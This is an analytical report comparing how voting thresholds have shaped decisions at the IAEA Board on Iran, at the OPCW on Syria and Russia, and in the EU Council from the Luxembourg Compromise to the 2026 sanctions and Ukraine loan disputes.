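| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 | Fails by 1 |

Every resolution from 2024 on would have failed, the last by one vote. But no more than three governments voted against any of the ten resolutions, and all would have passed under a two-thirds rule that counted only yes and no votes.

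Under a two-thirds rule, the result of September 2026 would have depended on whether members that had lost their vote were counted. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, one member did not vote because it was behind on its payments to the agency. If the rule required two-thirds of all 35 members, the missing vote would count as a no and the resolution would fail, with 23 of the 24 votes needed. It would pass with none to spare if the rule excluded members that had lost their vote, since the requirement would then be 23 of 34.

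The recount applies another rule to the votes as cast, but governments might have voted differently under that rule. If 24 votes had been needed, 12 governments could have blocked a resolution by abstaining, and everyone would have known it. Some abstainers might then have voted yes to avoid being blamed for blocking the resolution. Others might have welcomed a way to protect Iran without openly voting no. The sponsors would probably have lobbied harder or softened their texts.

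The Board cannot meet without 24 governors, and in every vote from 2024 on, fewer than 24 voted yes. The remaining governors could therefore, in principle, have prevented the vote by staying away together. They attended, which suggests that many of the abstainers were content to let the resolutions pass. This is weak evidence, since a boycott is a far more hostile act than an abstention.

### Abuse of the Board, or patience?

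Iran and its allies say the majority is misusing the agency. In 2024 Iran, Russia, China and five other states called that June's resolution politically motivated, according to USIP. Iran's ambassador called the September 2026 report a "political tool", and his mission complained that the Board had adopted it "nonconsensually". The agency's rules do not require consensus, but the complaint shows that governments still expect the Board to seek it.

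The strongest fact on their side is that Israel began bombing Iran the day after the 2025 finding. But the Board's resolution did not authorise force, and there were signs of a coming attack before the vote. Jones notes that the United States had announced the day before the vote that it was withdrawing non-essential staff from the region, and that President Trump had warned of possible strikes. The timing therefore doesn't show that the finding caused the attack, though it does show that governments voting on compliance cannot control how others act after a finding.

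There were grounds for the finding. Two weeks earlier, the agency had concluded that three of the four sites it was investigating had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme, and Iran had not credibly explained the uranium. Checking for undeclared nuclear material and activities is the core of the agency's mandate. But the programme had ended in the early 2000s, so the urgency in June 2025 is harder to explain by the evidence alone. Some of the sponsors may well have had political motives for the timing, but that would not make the finding false.

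Iran also argues that its enemies bombed its facilities, disrupted the inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext. This argument applies more to the demands for access in November 2025 and June 2026 than to the finding, which, as Murphy points out, predates the war.

The sponsors describe the same period as one of restraint. In a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK Government, 2026), the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom argue that the Statute obliged the Board to report Iran as soon as it had found non-compliance. They say the Board put this off in June 2025 because of a "strong, shared desire" to give Iran time to change course. It delayed again in September and in November, by which time UN sanctions on Iran had returned, and again in March and June 2026. By September 2026 the Board had waited almost 15 months. In the latest reporting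 period, Iran had not let inspectors into any of its nuclear facilities.

The sponsors gave this account while asking for votes. Patience may have failed because Iran never meant to cooperate, as the sponsors imply, or because the war made cooperation impossible, as Iran says. The record of those months is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Did the voting rule cause the delay?

The voting threshold was not an obstacle to reporting Iran. The June 2025 finding had 19 supporters, and reporting it also required only a simple majority. If those supporters had held together, a proposal to report Iran would have passed by 19 votes to 14 even if all 11 abstainers had joined the three opponents.

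Some of the 19 may have accepted the finding only because it came without a report to the Security Council. The sponsors of the 2005 finding had kept Russia and China from voting against it in roughly the same way. If some of the 19 did vote for that reason, there was no majority for reporting Iran at once, and the delay reflected what the members wanted.

The sponsors did gain votes while they waited. The Board's membership changes each year at the end of the agency's General Conference, later in September, so the same 35 states voted in November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026. Support rose from 19 to 21 to 23, abstentions fell from 12 to 10 to 8, and Russia, China and Niger voted against each time. The sponsors didn't need the extra votes to win, but they may have wanted them because a broad majority makes a decision harder to dismiss as the work of a few Western governments. Iran's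 continued refusal to admit inspectors could also have changed minds, whatever the sponsors' tactics.

What happens when the Board does not vote has mattered more than the size of the majority it needs. Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council. Read literally, this requires no further vote once the Board has found non-compliance. In practice the Board has treated the report as a separate decision, so nothing goes to the Security Council until a majority votes to send it. This helps members who oppose a report and those who support one but would rather wait.

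Lawyers disagree about whether the Board has discretion over reporting a state. In 2003 the agency's legal office advised that it does, because under the safeguards agreements the Board "may" report a state if the agency cannot verify that the state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons. Laura Rockwood, a former legal adviser to the agency, defends this view by arguing that some states with safeguards agreements are not members of the agency, so the Statute cannot govern their cases. Others argue that the Statute binds the Board whatever the agency has agreed with a particular state. John Carlson, an Australian safeguards expert, suggests a compromise in which the Statute's stricter wording would apply to clear violations and the agreements' looser wording to doubtful ones.

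In 2026, the four sponsors held that reporting is mandatory. But three of them had removed the report from their own draft in 2005, and all four had sponsored the 2025 finding, which came without a report.

Goldschmidt has proposed removing the choice. Under his plan, any report by the Director General about a particular state would count as a report of non-compliance unless it said otherwise, and the Board would pass it to the Security Council automatically. Findlay objects that the Board has benefited from its flexibility, and that a Director General could avoid the automatic step by stating that a report was not one of non-compliance. Automatic referral also would not guarantee action by the Security Council. The Council received the North Korean case in April 1993 and imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after the country had tested a nuclear weapon. Russia and China can veto any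 Council action against Iran.

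## How does the two-thirds rule work at the chemical weapons agency?

The OPCW already uses the kind of two-thirds threshold that would have defeated the IAEA Board's recent resolutions on Iran. Its members had to apply that threshold in a hard case, when Syria's government was using chemical weapons and Russia, a much stronger member, was protecting it.

### Two bodies, two counts

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides decisions between two bodies. The OPCW Council first considers doubts about a state's compliance. It can set the state a deadline to fix the problem, recommend measures to the full membership, and take grave and urgent cases straight to the United Nations. The Conference of the States Parties passes the budget, elects the OPCW Council and can suspend a member's rights. Each of the 193 members has one vote in the Conference. The treaty does not allow the Conference to expel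 a member.

Both bodies need two-thirds for matters of substance, but they count it differently.

| | OPCW Council | Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 41 | 193 |
| Matters of substance | Two-thirds of all members (28 votes) | Two-thirds of those voting yes or no |
| Procedure | Majority of all members (21 votes) | Majority of those voting yes or no |
| Effect of abstaining | Same as voting no | None |
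| Required step before a vote on substance | None | 24 hours' delay to seek consensus |

Under the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997), the Council also needs only 21 votes to make an urgent decision to send extra assistance to a state facing chemical weapons.

The 24-hour delay came out of a disagreement between the Cold War blocs. De Guttry (1991), writing while governments were still negotiating the treaty, reported in *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* that the Soviet Union strongly preferred consensus, while the United States and other Western states wanted majority voting. The compromise was to try for consensus first and then vote, with a time limit to keep the first stage short. De Guttry expected the OPCW Council to work in the same two stages, but the final treaty has no consensus stage for the Council. Its members have usually sought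 consensus anyway.

De Guttry also worried about a smaller clause. If members disagree about whether a question is procedural, it counts as a matter of substance unless two-thirds decide otherwise. One objection can therefore subject a question to the stricter voting rule for substance.

### The Syria votes

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and agreed to destroy its chemical weapons. According to *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on the disarmament blog The Trench, it carried out more than 300 chemical attacks between 2014 and 2018. A joint UN-OPCW team was responsible for identifying the attackers until November 2017, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the UN Security Council. The OPCW's own inspectors could still establish that a chemical weapon had been used, but they had no authority to identify the attacker.

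Britain proposed giving the OPCW that authority. At a special session in June 2018, the Conference approved the proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 27 abstentions. It needed 71 votes to pass. Russia had stopped the joint team with a single veto seven months earlier, but it could not prevent the OPCW from taking over much the same work. A Russian minister told reporters that the agency was "a Titanic which is leaking and has started to sink" (The Moscow Times, *Russia Envoy*, 2018).

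The British proposal would probably have been harder to pass in the OPCW Council. That April, Russia had asked the Council to set up a joint British-Russian inquiry into the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former double agent, in England. Six members voted in favor, 15 voted against, and 17 abstained. The subject was different, but neither side came close to 28 votes.

In November 2018 Russia and China proposed a draft to curb the new powers, but it failed with 30 votes in favour and 82 against. Later that day the Conference was due to hold its first vote on the budget, which it usually passed by consensus (The Moscow Times' *Russia-Backed Move to Curb Powers of Chemical Weapons Watchdog Fails* (2018)). The 2019 budget included funds for identifying attackers, and an observer's report by CBW Events attributes the failure of consensus to the dispute over the June decision. The budget passed,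 but if it had needed consensus, the states that lost in June could have denied the new team money or held up the whole agency's funding until the majority gave way.

In April 2020 the team published its first report, which blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. Forty delegations then sponsored a draft decision in the OPCW Council. The draft gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and related facilities, and provided for inspections twice a year at two air bases (Masterson (2020), in *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*).

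The decision passed on 9 July 2020 with 29 votes in favour, one more than the 28 needed, 3 against and 9 abstentions. OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Fourth Session of the Executive Council* (2020) lists China, Iran and Russia as the three opponents. Algeria, Bangladesh, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Of the members that voted for or against, 91% were in favour, but the decision would have failed if two of its supporters had abstained.

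At least six of the 29 supporters had not backed the June 2018 decision. Argentina, Brazil and Guatemala had abstained then, the Philippines had voted no, and El Salvador and Senegal had not registered for the session. If any two of the six had not voted yes in 2020, Syria would have faced no deadline. The evidence was stronger by then, since investigators had named a culprit, but we cannot tell from the votes whether that is why the six voted yes. Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates had voted yes in 2018 but abstained in 2020.

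Syria missed the deadline. The pandemic had split that year's Conference into two sittings, the first mainly for the budget, so the question of a penalty waited until April 2021. In March, Russia asked that the OPCW Council discuss the draft suspension first, according to OPCW (2021). Russia may have hoped for a better result there because abstentions in the Council would count against the suspension. The Conference suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, the first such penalty in the treaty's 24 years. Syria could no longer vote in either body, stand for the OPCW Council or hold office in the agency.

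Under the Conference's rule, opponents needed 44 no votes to defeat a proposal with 87 yes votes. They had 15, so 29 of the 34 abstainers would have had to vote with Syria in a roll call.

### What the other count would have done

The next table shows how the main Conference votes would have turned out if passing had required two-thirds of all 193 members, or 129 votes. The figures for 2023 come from FDD's *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024).

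| Conference vote | For | Against | Abstained | Yes votes needed | If 129 were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to identify attackers, June 2018 | 82 | 24 | 27 | 71 | Fails by 47 |
| Suspension of Syria, April 2021 | 87 | 15 | 34 | 68 | Fails by 42 |
| Budget, late 2023 | 98 | 8 | 21 | 71 | Fails by 31 |
| Limits on chemical exports to Syria, late 2023 | 69 | 10 | 45 | 53 | Fails by 60 |

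Even the budget would have failed under a 129-vote rule, mainly because of low attendance. In April 2021, 43 states did not register for the session, and another 14 registered but did not vote because they were out of the room or too far behind on their payments. Only 136 states took part, so nearly all of them would have had to agree to reach 129 votes. Counting all members is workable in the OPCW Council, whose members keep permanent delegations in The Hague, and all 41 voted in July 2020.

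The recount also shows a weakness in the Conference's two-thirds rule, which does not guarantee broad support. Fewer than half the members made two of the most contentious decisions in the agency's history. The 87 states that suspended Syria made up 45% of the membership, and the 82 that created the new investigating power made up 42%.

### Russian obstruction or Western politics?

*OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021), the memo that counted 38 frequent abstainers, was the first public study of how OPCW members vote. It was published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), which is hawkish on Russia and Iran. FDD examined the 29 votes on public record from October 2018 to March 2021, 15 in the Conference and 14 in the OPCW Council, and classed 27 states as "adverse" voters, meaning that they regularly sided with Russia. FDD concluded that Russia had delayed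 decisions since 2017 but had not managed to halt the agency's work. It credited the two-thirds rule and, even more, the open ballot for keeping that work going.

The memo urges the American government to use trade, aid and security ties to win over the abstainers. Its counts rest on public records, but its labels sort states by whether they voted as Washington wished, and states can vote no for other reasons. As The Trench points out, some states seem to have opposed budgets because they disliked moving unspent money to the new team, or wanted more for technical cooperation. Brazil voted for the 2020 deadline and the 2021 suspension, then voted with Russia against the 2023 budget.

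Russia and China see the same votes as an abuse of the majority's power. Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian ambassador, called the July 2020 decision "politically motivated". In its *Explanation of Vote on the Draft Decision* (2020), China complained that "Dialogue has been replaced by voting" and warned that some members were turning the agency into a tool for suppressing others. China also holds that the Convention does not allow the agency to name attackers.

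The complaint is weak on procedure. The treaty requires the Conference to seek consensus "as far as possible" but then expressly provides for a vote, and it requires even less of the OPCW Council. The July 2020 vote also does not fit well with the charge that one bloc was running the agency. Only 12 of the 29 yes votes came from members of NATO, the Western military alliance. The sponsors needed at least 16 more, and they got them partly by winning every Latin American member. Some of the other supporters, such as Japan and Australia, are close American allies, but the votes of Ghana, Senegal and Brazil are harder to explain that way. A simple majority of those voting would have required far less persuasion, since 32 members took a side and 17 votes would have been enough.

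China's warning about division has held up better. The Trench warned in 2021 that states in Africa, Asia and Latin America could come to see these votes as a quarrel between East and West, and stop taking sides. When the Conference recommended limits on exports to Syria in 2023, abstentions reached 45, the most in any recorded OPCW vote, and yes votes fell to 69. This is only weak evidence that the Trench was right, because the 2023 proposal was different and states that export chemicals may have had their own reasons to hesitate.

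### What one objector can do under consensus

The OPCW still makes some decisions by consensus, so the two rules can be compared with the same members and the same dispute. Every five years it holds a review conference to assess the treaty. The 2018 conference ended without a final report because members could not agree on what to write about Syria (a dispute over the United States not recognizing Palestine also played a part). The 2023 conference also produced no report, after Russia, China, Iran, Syria, Cuba and a few others rejected a draft that mentioned Russian and Syrian violations. According to FDD, members can adopt the report only by consensus. The Convention treats review conferences as special sessions of the Conference, where members can normally vote, so this requirement seems to come from custom or the meeting's own procedure rather than from the treaty.

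Later in 2023, the Conference passed its budget and the export limits over the opposition of many of the same governments. Under a consensus rule, Russia or Syria alone could very likely have stopped every Syria decision.

The possibility of a vote also weakens an objector's bargaining position. In March 2023 Romania was the only candidate to chair the OPCW Council, and Russia refused to let it take the post without a ballot. An official close to the agency told FDD that Russia had offered its support in exchange for a promise that it could keep its own seat. The others refused the deal and held the ballot, and Russia reportedly cast the only vote against Romania.

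The two-thirds rule caused some delay. FDD notes that when abstentions left a draft short of 28 votes, the OPCW Council had to take it up again at a later meeting or pass it to the Conference. In the Syria case, however, the threshold seems to have added little delay. The July 2020 decision came three months after the investigators' report, and the penalty followed nine months later, after a 90-day deadline and a postponed session. Russia's Security Council veto, the creation of a new team and the investigation itself probably took up most of the four years between the attacks and the penalty.

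Governments rarely call a vote they expect to lose, so an unbroken run of victories proves less than it seems to. Most of the decisions missing from the record concern Russia itself. Investigators linked Novichok nerve agents, first developed in the Soviet Union, to the poisoning of Skripal in 2018 and of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Members did not vote on penalties in either case. In October 2021 they sent Russia a formal request for clarification about Navalny and received more than 200 pages of denials.

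FDD reported in early 2024 that the United States and its allies seemed to fear defections if they proposed measures against Russia. If so, the threshold did block action, even without a vote. FDD's 2021 memo raises another possible reason for holding back, which is that a suspended Russia might leave the Convention, ending inspections there. The voting record is consistent with both explanations.

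### Russia loses its seat

Since the OPCW Council's threshold is a fixed 28 votes, who its 41 members are matters as much as the two-thirds fraction. The treaty gives Eastern Europe five seats, which the region's states are supposed to fill by agreement. When they cannot agree, the Conference elects the members by secret ballot. In November 2023 Russia came last of four candidates for three seats and lost its place on the Council for the first time, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023).

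Russia has lost every year since. In 2025 Slovenia won 122 votes, Slovakia 107 and Ukraine 99 (Krychkovska (2025), in *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*), while Russia won 51, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. On 24 November 2026 Russia won 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026).

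Those 46 votes are about three times the number that openly opposed Syria's suspension. The comparison is imperfect because states could evidently back more than one candidate, as the 2025 totals far exceed the membership, and because voting for Russia as a candidate is a milder act than voting to protect Syria. Still, the gap fits FDD's view that open ballots keep states voting with the majority.

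Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, objected that states with common military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the seats (Sputnik's *俄常驻代表* (2026)). If his count is right, these states have at least 14 of the 41 seats, enough to stop any decision of substance by voting together, though a bloc of 14 would still need 14 other votes to pass one. Russia also has an argument from the treaty's text, under which one Eastern European seat should "as a rule" go to the state with the region's most significant chemical industry, which is probably Russia. The wording allows exceptions, but four defeats in a row are beginning to look like more than an exception. The two-thirds requirement gives a minority no protection here, because it applies to the OPCW Council's decisions and not to the choice of its members.

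### Lifting the suspension

Under the 2021 decision, Syria's suspension would last until members decided that it had fully declared its weapons and the facilities that made them, the Oman Observer reported at the time. The suspension would continue unless two-thirds voted to end it, so any 14 members of the OPCW Council could have kept Syria out by abstaining.

After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, Syria's new authorities promised to cooperate and reported finding remnants of a secret weapons programme. On 9 July 2026 the OPCW Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a draft from Qatar that 66 other states co-sponsored (Abdulghany (2026), in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*). The agency cited "a significant change in circumstances", although it still had leftover weapons to eliminate. Reuters'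 *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the original suspension as largely symbolic. That may be why it was easy to lift, since no member had much to gain by keeping it. Members might have more to gain by keeping a penalty that shut a rival out of a valuable market or technology.

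## How did the EU move from national vetoes to a double majority, and what did the change do?

The European Union grew out of the European Economic Community (EEC), which began work in 1958 with six members. Its ministers started with national vetoes. Over the next half-century they gave up the veto on most subjects but kept it for foreign policy, tax and a few others. As at the OPCW, the same governments work under two voting rules, but in the EU they do so all the time and on far more subjects.

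### France's empty chair

The EEC's founding treaty provided for majority voting from January 1966. France, Germany and Italy would have four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision would need 12 of the 17 votes. The other five members would have 13 votes between them, so they could outvote France.

The French president, Charles de Gaulle, saw this as an unacceptable loss of sovereignty. According to CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, his government also feared that a majority would undo the common agricultural policy, which the other members had been reluctant to accept. A plan to give the European Commission, the EEC's executive, more budgetary power deepened the dispute. On 1 July 1965 France recalled its representative from Brussels, and its ministers stayed away from meetings for six months.

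The "empty chair" crisis ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg Compromise. All six governments accepted that when a majority decision touched a member's "very important interests", ministers would try for a reasonable time to find a solution that everyone could adopt. France added that the discussion must continue until all agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the text recorded the disagreement. A British minister, quoted in Hansard (1974), the record of the British Parliament, called the compromise "a practical understanding" that left the treaties unchanged.

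The formal rule remained 12 votes of 17, but the Compromise did not define what counted as a very important interest or say who would decide, so each government judged for itself. CVCE reports that members came to treat unanimity as the normal procedure and used the Compromise to block decisions on quite minor matters. For about twenty years, this informal understanding raised the threshold further than any treaty amendment had. The "Vienna spirit" at the IAEA has been a weaker custom, since a majority there can still call a vote when talks fail.

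### A veto that depended on the other members

Britain, which joined in 1973, tested the Compromise twice, in cases a minister described to Parliament (Hansard 1986). In July 1978 Britain declared that fisheries agreements with Sweden and the Faroe Islands affected its "fundamental national interests", and ministers held no vote. In May 1982 it asked ministers to postpone a vote on farm prices because it was unhappy about the overall Community budget. Too few governments backed the request, and others argued that a state could invoke the Compromise only for an interest directly related to the subject under discussion. Belgium, which chaired the meeting, held the vote anyway, according to a later answer in Hansard, and the prices passed.

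A speaker in the House of Lords that month doubted whether Britain had used the veto properly, since it had held up farm prices "to get what we wanted out of the budget" (Hansard, 1982). A 1982 British paper, published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, rejected that criticism but conceded that ministers had adopted the prices legally, because the Compromise was "only a convention". The government therefore hoped to have the veto written into a new European agreement.

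Britain had little choice, because a veto based on custom works only while the other members honour it. They stopped honouring it in 1982, when Britain used it to gain something on another subject.

### From negotiated weights to two tests

The Single European Act, a treaty amendment that took effect in July 1987, let ministers decide many more matters by qualified majority. By then the EEC had twelve members, and the habit of waiting for all of them to agree had become hard to sustain.

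Each member still had a negotiated number of votes. From November 2004, the Treaty of Nice required a proposal to win 232 of 321 votes, from states representing 62% of the population, according to vLex's *Council of Ministers*. By 2014, after further enlargement, the requirement was 260 of 352. *Weighting of votes in the Council*, an EU glossary entry, lists 27 to 29 votes for the largest states, 7 to 14 for medium-sized ones and 3 or 4 for small ones. Votes were only loosely tied to population. Poland had 27 and Germany 29, although Germany had more than twice as many people.

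The Treaty of Lisbon replaced the weights with the present double majority in November 2014. As a concession, any member could ask for the old rule in a particular vote until the end of March 2017 (Poptcheva and Devaney, 2014). According to *New method of calculating a qualified majority*, a fact sheet from the German statistical office Destatis, the change was meant to make decisions easier and to move the system closer to "one citizen - one vote".

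The change also shifted power towards the largest states. Under the old weights, Poland, Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia together had 58 votes, nearly two-thirds of what they needed to block a law. Under the new population test they had a little over a third of what they needed, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment. The group welcomed the change because those four governments would find it harder to block or weaken climate laws. This was a fairly open example of how governments and campaigners often judge a threshold by whom it helps.

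### How the double majority works in 2026

Under the double majority rule, a proposal from the Commission needs the support of at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) sets that population at 452,162,974 for votes in 2026, so the supporting states must represent at least 293,905,933 people.

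Any 13 states can block a proposal, however small they are. So can any group of at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population, about 158 million people.

The five largest states hold 66% of the population, so they can meet the population test by themselves, but they still need ten other governments. The fifteen smallest meet the test for the number of states with only 13.7% of the population. The thirteen smallest, with under 10% of the population, can stop any proposal. Germany and France together hold 33.6%, just short of a blocking share, and would also need two more states to reach the minimum of four. Finland and Malta would be enough.

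A recent EU trade agreement with Mercosur, the bloc of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, nearly failed to meet the population requirement. In mid-December 2025 it lacked a qualified majority, so the Commission's president had to postpone the signing, according to Belga News Agency's *EU member states approve Mersocur free trade agreement*. She then offered changes to the farming provisions to win over Italy. When ambassadors voted on 9 January 2026, 21 states were in favour, five (Austria, France, Hungary, Ireland and Poland) were against, and Belgium abstained (Country Guide, *EU states back record South America trade deal after 25 years*).

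| Coalition | States in favour (15 needed) | Population in favour (65% needed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The January vote, with Italy in favour | 21 | 310.0 million (68.6%) | Passes |
| The same vote with Italy against | 20 | 250.4 million (55.4%) | Fails |

Belgium's abstention counted as opposition, but the six states outside the majority held only 31.4% of the population. Adding Italy would have raised their share to 44.6%. Il Sole 24 Ore, the Italian business newspaper, credited Italy's vote with securing the result. The majority exceeded the population threshold by only 16 million people, so Germany, Spain, Romania or the Netherlands could also have blocked the deal by changing sides, but Italy mattered most because it was undecided.

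A majority had overridden France on a question that mattered greatly to its farmers, which was close to what de Gaulle's government had feared sixty years earlier.

A proposal needs support from more states if it does not come from the Commission or from the High Representative, who runs the EU's foreign policy. The requirement rises to 72% of member states, or 20 of 27, with the same 65% of the population, so eight states can block the proposal instead of 13. Measures drafted by the EU's executive are therefore easier to pass than those that governments draft among themselves.

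Governments without enough votes to block a decision can still call for further talks if they reach 55% of either kind of blocking minority. This procedure, described in EU Monitor's *European Council decides by qualified majority*, is named after Ioannina, the Greek city where ministers agreed an earlier version in 1994. For population, the threshold is 55% of 35%, or about 19% of the EU total. The five states that voted against the Mercosur deal had 28.8%, so they could probably have used this procedure.

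Transport & Environment traces the present version to Polish lobbying in 2007 and says that a simple majority of states can end the delay. Like the OPCW's 24-hour pause, the delay gives a minority time to bargain but no veto. It also relies on a count of states or people, so nobody has to decide whether an interest is vital.

### Why most laws still pass without opposition

About 80% of EU laws pass by qualified majority, according to the Council of the European Union, but ministers seldom outvote one another. Von Ondarza and Stürzer (2024), in *The State of Consensus in the EU*, analysed the Council's public votes since 2010 and found that governments generally sought consensus even when a majority was enough. Larger groups of states were almost never outvoted. Hungary and Poland were outvoted most often, though slightly less often than the United Kingdom had been before it left the EU.

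The Mercosur negotiations, in which Italy obtained concessions in exchange for its support, suggest one reason. Governments can usually count the votes before the meeting, so most bargaining happens while a doubtful government can still affect the result. Once a coalition is large enough, the remaining opponents have less to offer, and voting no in public mainly shows voters at home that they resisted. Many governments would rather accept a small change to the text and join the majority, partly because they may need the same colleagues' help on the next law.

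The voting record overstates agreement among governments. SWP's *EU Council Monitor*, the database behind the 2024 study, collects public votes from the official register. If a proposal lacks a majority, its sponsors can postpone the vote, as the Commission in effect did with Mercosur in December, and the register then shows no defeat. A government may also vote for a law it dislikes.

Open disagreement seems to be growing. EUmatrix's *EU Council* (2026), which analyzes votes from 2009 to 2025, reports a rise in minority positions, with a few governments responsible for a disproportionate share. Hungary was the clearest outlier. The rise may reflect harder subjects or more hostile governments, and it began well before the double-majority rule could have been the only cause.

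Jim Cloos, an analyst quoted by Euronews (2025), thinks the habit of consensus matters more than the formal rule, so the EU does not absolutely need to change the rule. But the habit has worked differently under different rules. After 1966, ministers waited because one objector could hold up a decision. Now they negotiate with objectors they can outvote, which limits what objectors can demand. Voting records cannot show whether this made lawmaking faster; statistical studies of how long laws take are better suited to that question.

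### The same governments under unanimity

In foreign policy, a single government can still veto a decision. Euronews (2026) reported in March that Michal Ovádek of University College London had counted 48 vetoes on foreign policy, budgets and the admission of new members. Hungary cast 21 of them, Poland 7, and Greece, the Netherlands and Austria 2 each. The count excludes proposals that officials dropped because they expected a veto, so it probably understates how often the rule affected a decision.

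Hungary's most consequential recent veto concerned a €90 billion loan to Ukraine, which EU leaders agreed to in December 2025. Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia did not support the loan, so the leaders agreed that the other 24 states would cover all of it, according to Meduza's *EU approves large loan to Ukraine and 20th sanctions package against Russia* (2026). The loan needed only a qualified majority, but the EU first had to adjust its budget by unanimous decision, as Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets* explains. Hungary had agreed to let the loan proceed, but it could still block the budget change.

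In late January 2026 a Russian strike on a Ukrainian pumping station interrupted Russian oil deliveries to Hungary and Slovakia through the Druzhba pipeline. Hungary blamed Ukraine for the stoppage and announced on 20 February that it would block the EU's loan to Ukraine until the oil returned (Sinico, *Hungary threatens veto of €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine*, 2026). Three days later Hungary and Slovakia also blocked the EU's 20th package of sanctions against Russia (Insurance Journal, *EU's Russia Sanctions Hit Roadblock Put Up by Hungary, Slovakia*, 2026).

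The EU formally adopted both measures on 23 April, a day after Slovakia's deputy prime minister and the Hungarian oil company MOL confirmed that oil was flowing again. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, called the resumed flow the direct reason Hungary withdrew its veto on the loan. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, had also lost an election earlier that month, which may have made keeping the veto less useful to him.

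The dispute had delayed the loan and the sanctions by about two months. Hungary was not paying for the loan, so it was not protecting its own budget. It had a real interest in the oil, but it pursued that interest by blocking a decision about something else. Britain had tried much the same thing in 1982, and the other members had voted anyway. They could not do that in 2026 because the treaty gave Hungary its veto. Euronews (2026) pointed out that the EU has no formal test for separating a veto that protects sovereignty from one used as leverage on an unrelated issue.

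### After Orbán

After Orbán's defeat, Benton (2026) asked whether the problem had been Orbán or the unanimity rule. The next sanctions package, in July 2026, partly answered that question. Hungary caused no trouble, but other governments used or threatened vetoes to protect their own interests. The table draws on *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia* (Liboreiro and Bertuzzi, 2026) and adds each group's share of the EU's population.

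| Government | What it wanted | What it got | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | To keep shipping Russian liquefied gas | An exemption for customers outside the EU | 2.3% |
| Bulgaria | No sanctions on the head of the Russian Orthodox Church or the founder of the oil company Lukoil | Both names removed | 1.4% |
| Germany and Portugal | No curbs on Russian cod and pollock | Curbs removed | 20.8% |
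| France and Italy | No entry ban on Russian soldiers | A legal basis with little practical effect | 28.4% |
| Austria | Sanctions lifted on a company, to offset an Austrian bank's losses in Russia | A promise to find a solution later | 2.0% |

None of these groups had either four states or 35% of the population, so under a qualified majority each would have needed allies to block a measure. Finding them might not have been difficult, since the seven governments together represent 55% of the population and could have agreed to support one another's objections. Some of the others may also have been glad to see a measure dropped without having to oppose it themselves. Liboreiro and Bertuzzi note that Orbán had given them convenient cover.

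The package still passed on 23 July. OSW's *The EU's twenty-first sanctions package against Russia* (2026) lists new restrictions on banks, cryptocurrency, energy and trade in metal ores. An EU official told Liboreiro and Bertuzzi that 21 unanimous packages were "a great sign of unity". This is partly right, because unanimity did not stop the EU from building an extensive system of sanctions. The main problems with unanimity were delay and exemptions, and both were getting worse as governments ran out of measures that hurt Russia without hurting a member state.

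We can't credit the smoother record elsewhere to majority voting alone, because governments kept the veto for the subjects on which they most feared losing, and we should expect more conflict over those subjects under any rule. The EU provided a better comparison when it changed the voting rule for Russia's frozen assets, because the subject stayed the same.

### One measure under two rules

The EU froze the assets of Russia's central bank in 2022. Under the sanctions procedure, the freeze would expire every six months unless all 27 members renewed it. A single veto could therefore have ended a measure that every member had already approved, and Russia could have recovered the money.

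On 12 December 2025 the EU Council adopted a new freeze on Russian assets under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority. In a written vote, 25 states were in favour and two against, according to LaPresse's *EU countries give green light to indefinite freeze on Russian assets* (2025). Cook (2025), in *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets*, described the freeze as a way to prevent Hungary and Slovakia from vetoing support for Ukraine.

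The members had renewed the earlier freeze every time, but each renewal gave them an opportunity to demand something in return. The new rule removed that opportunity and changed the default, so the assets now stay frozen indefinitely. The EU has gone further with some budget penalties, which take effect unless a qualified majority rejects them.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU was entitled to adopt the freeze by qualified majority. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly a foreign policy measure, so adopting it this way violates the treaties. On this view, the majority avoided a veto by classifying the freeze as economic. The Council justified the freeze by saying that Russia's aggression had created serious economic risks for the EU. That is plausible too, since sanctions nearly always have both economic and foreign policy purposes.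 When the voting rule depends on how drafters classify a measure, they have an incentive to choose the classification that gives them the rule they prefer.

In *Article 122 TFEU*, an analysis for the Swedish research institute SIEPS, Kreilinger (2025) warned that states strongly opposed to the move might retaliate by blocking later decisions that still needed unanimity. He also warned that Article 122 allows little democratic control or transparency. Hungary blocked the loan ten weeks later, but it cited the oil dispute as its reason, so we cannot count this as retaliation.

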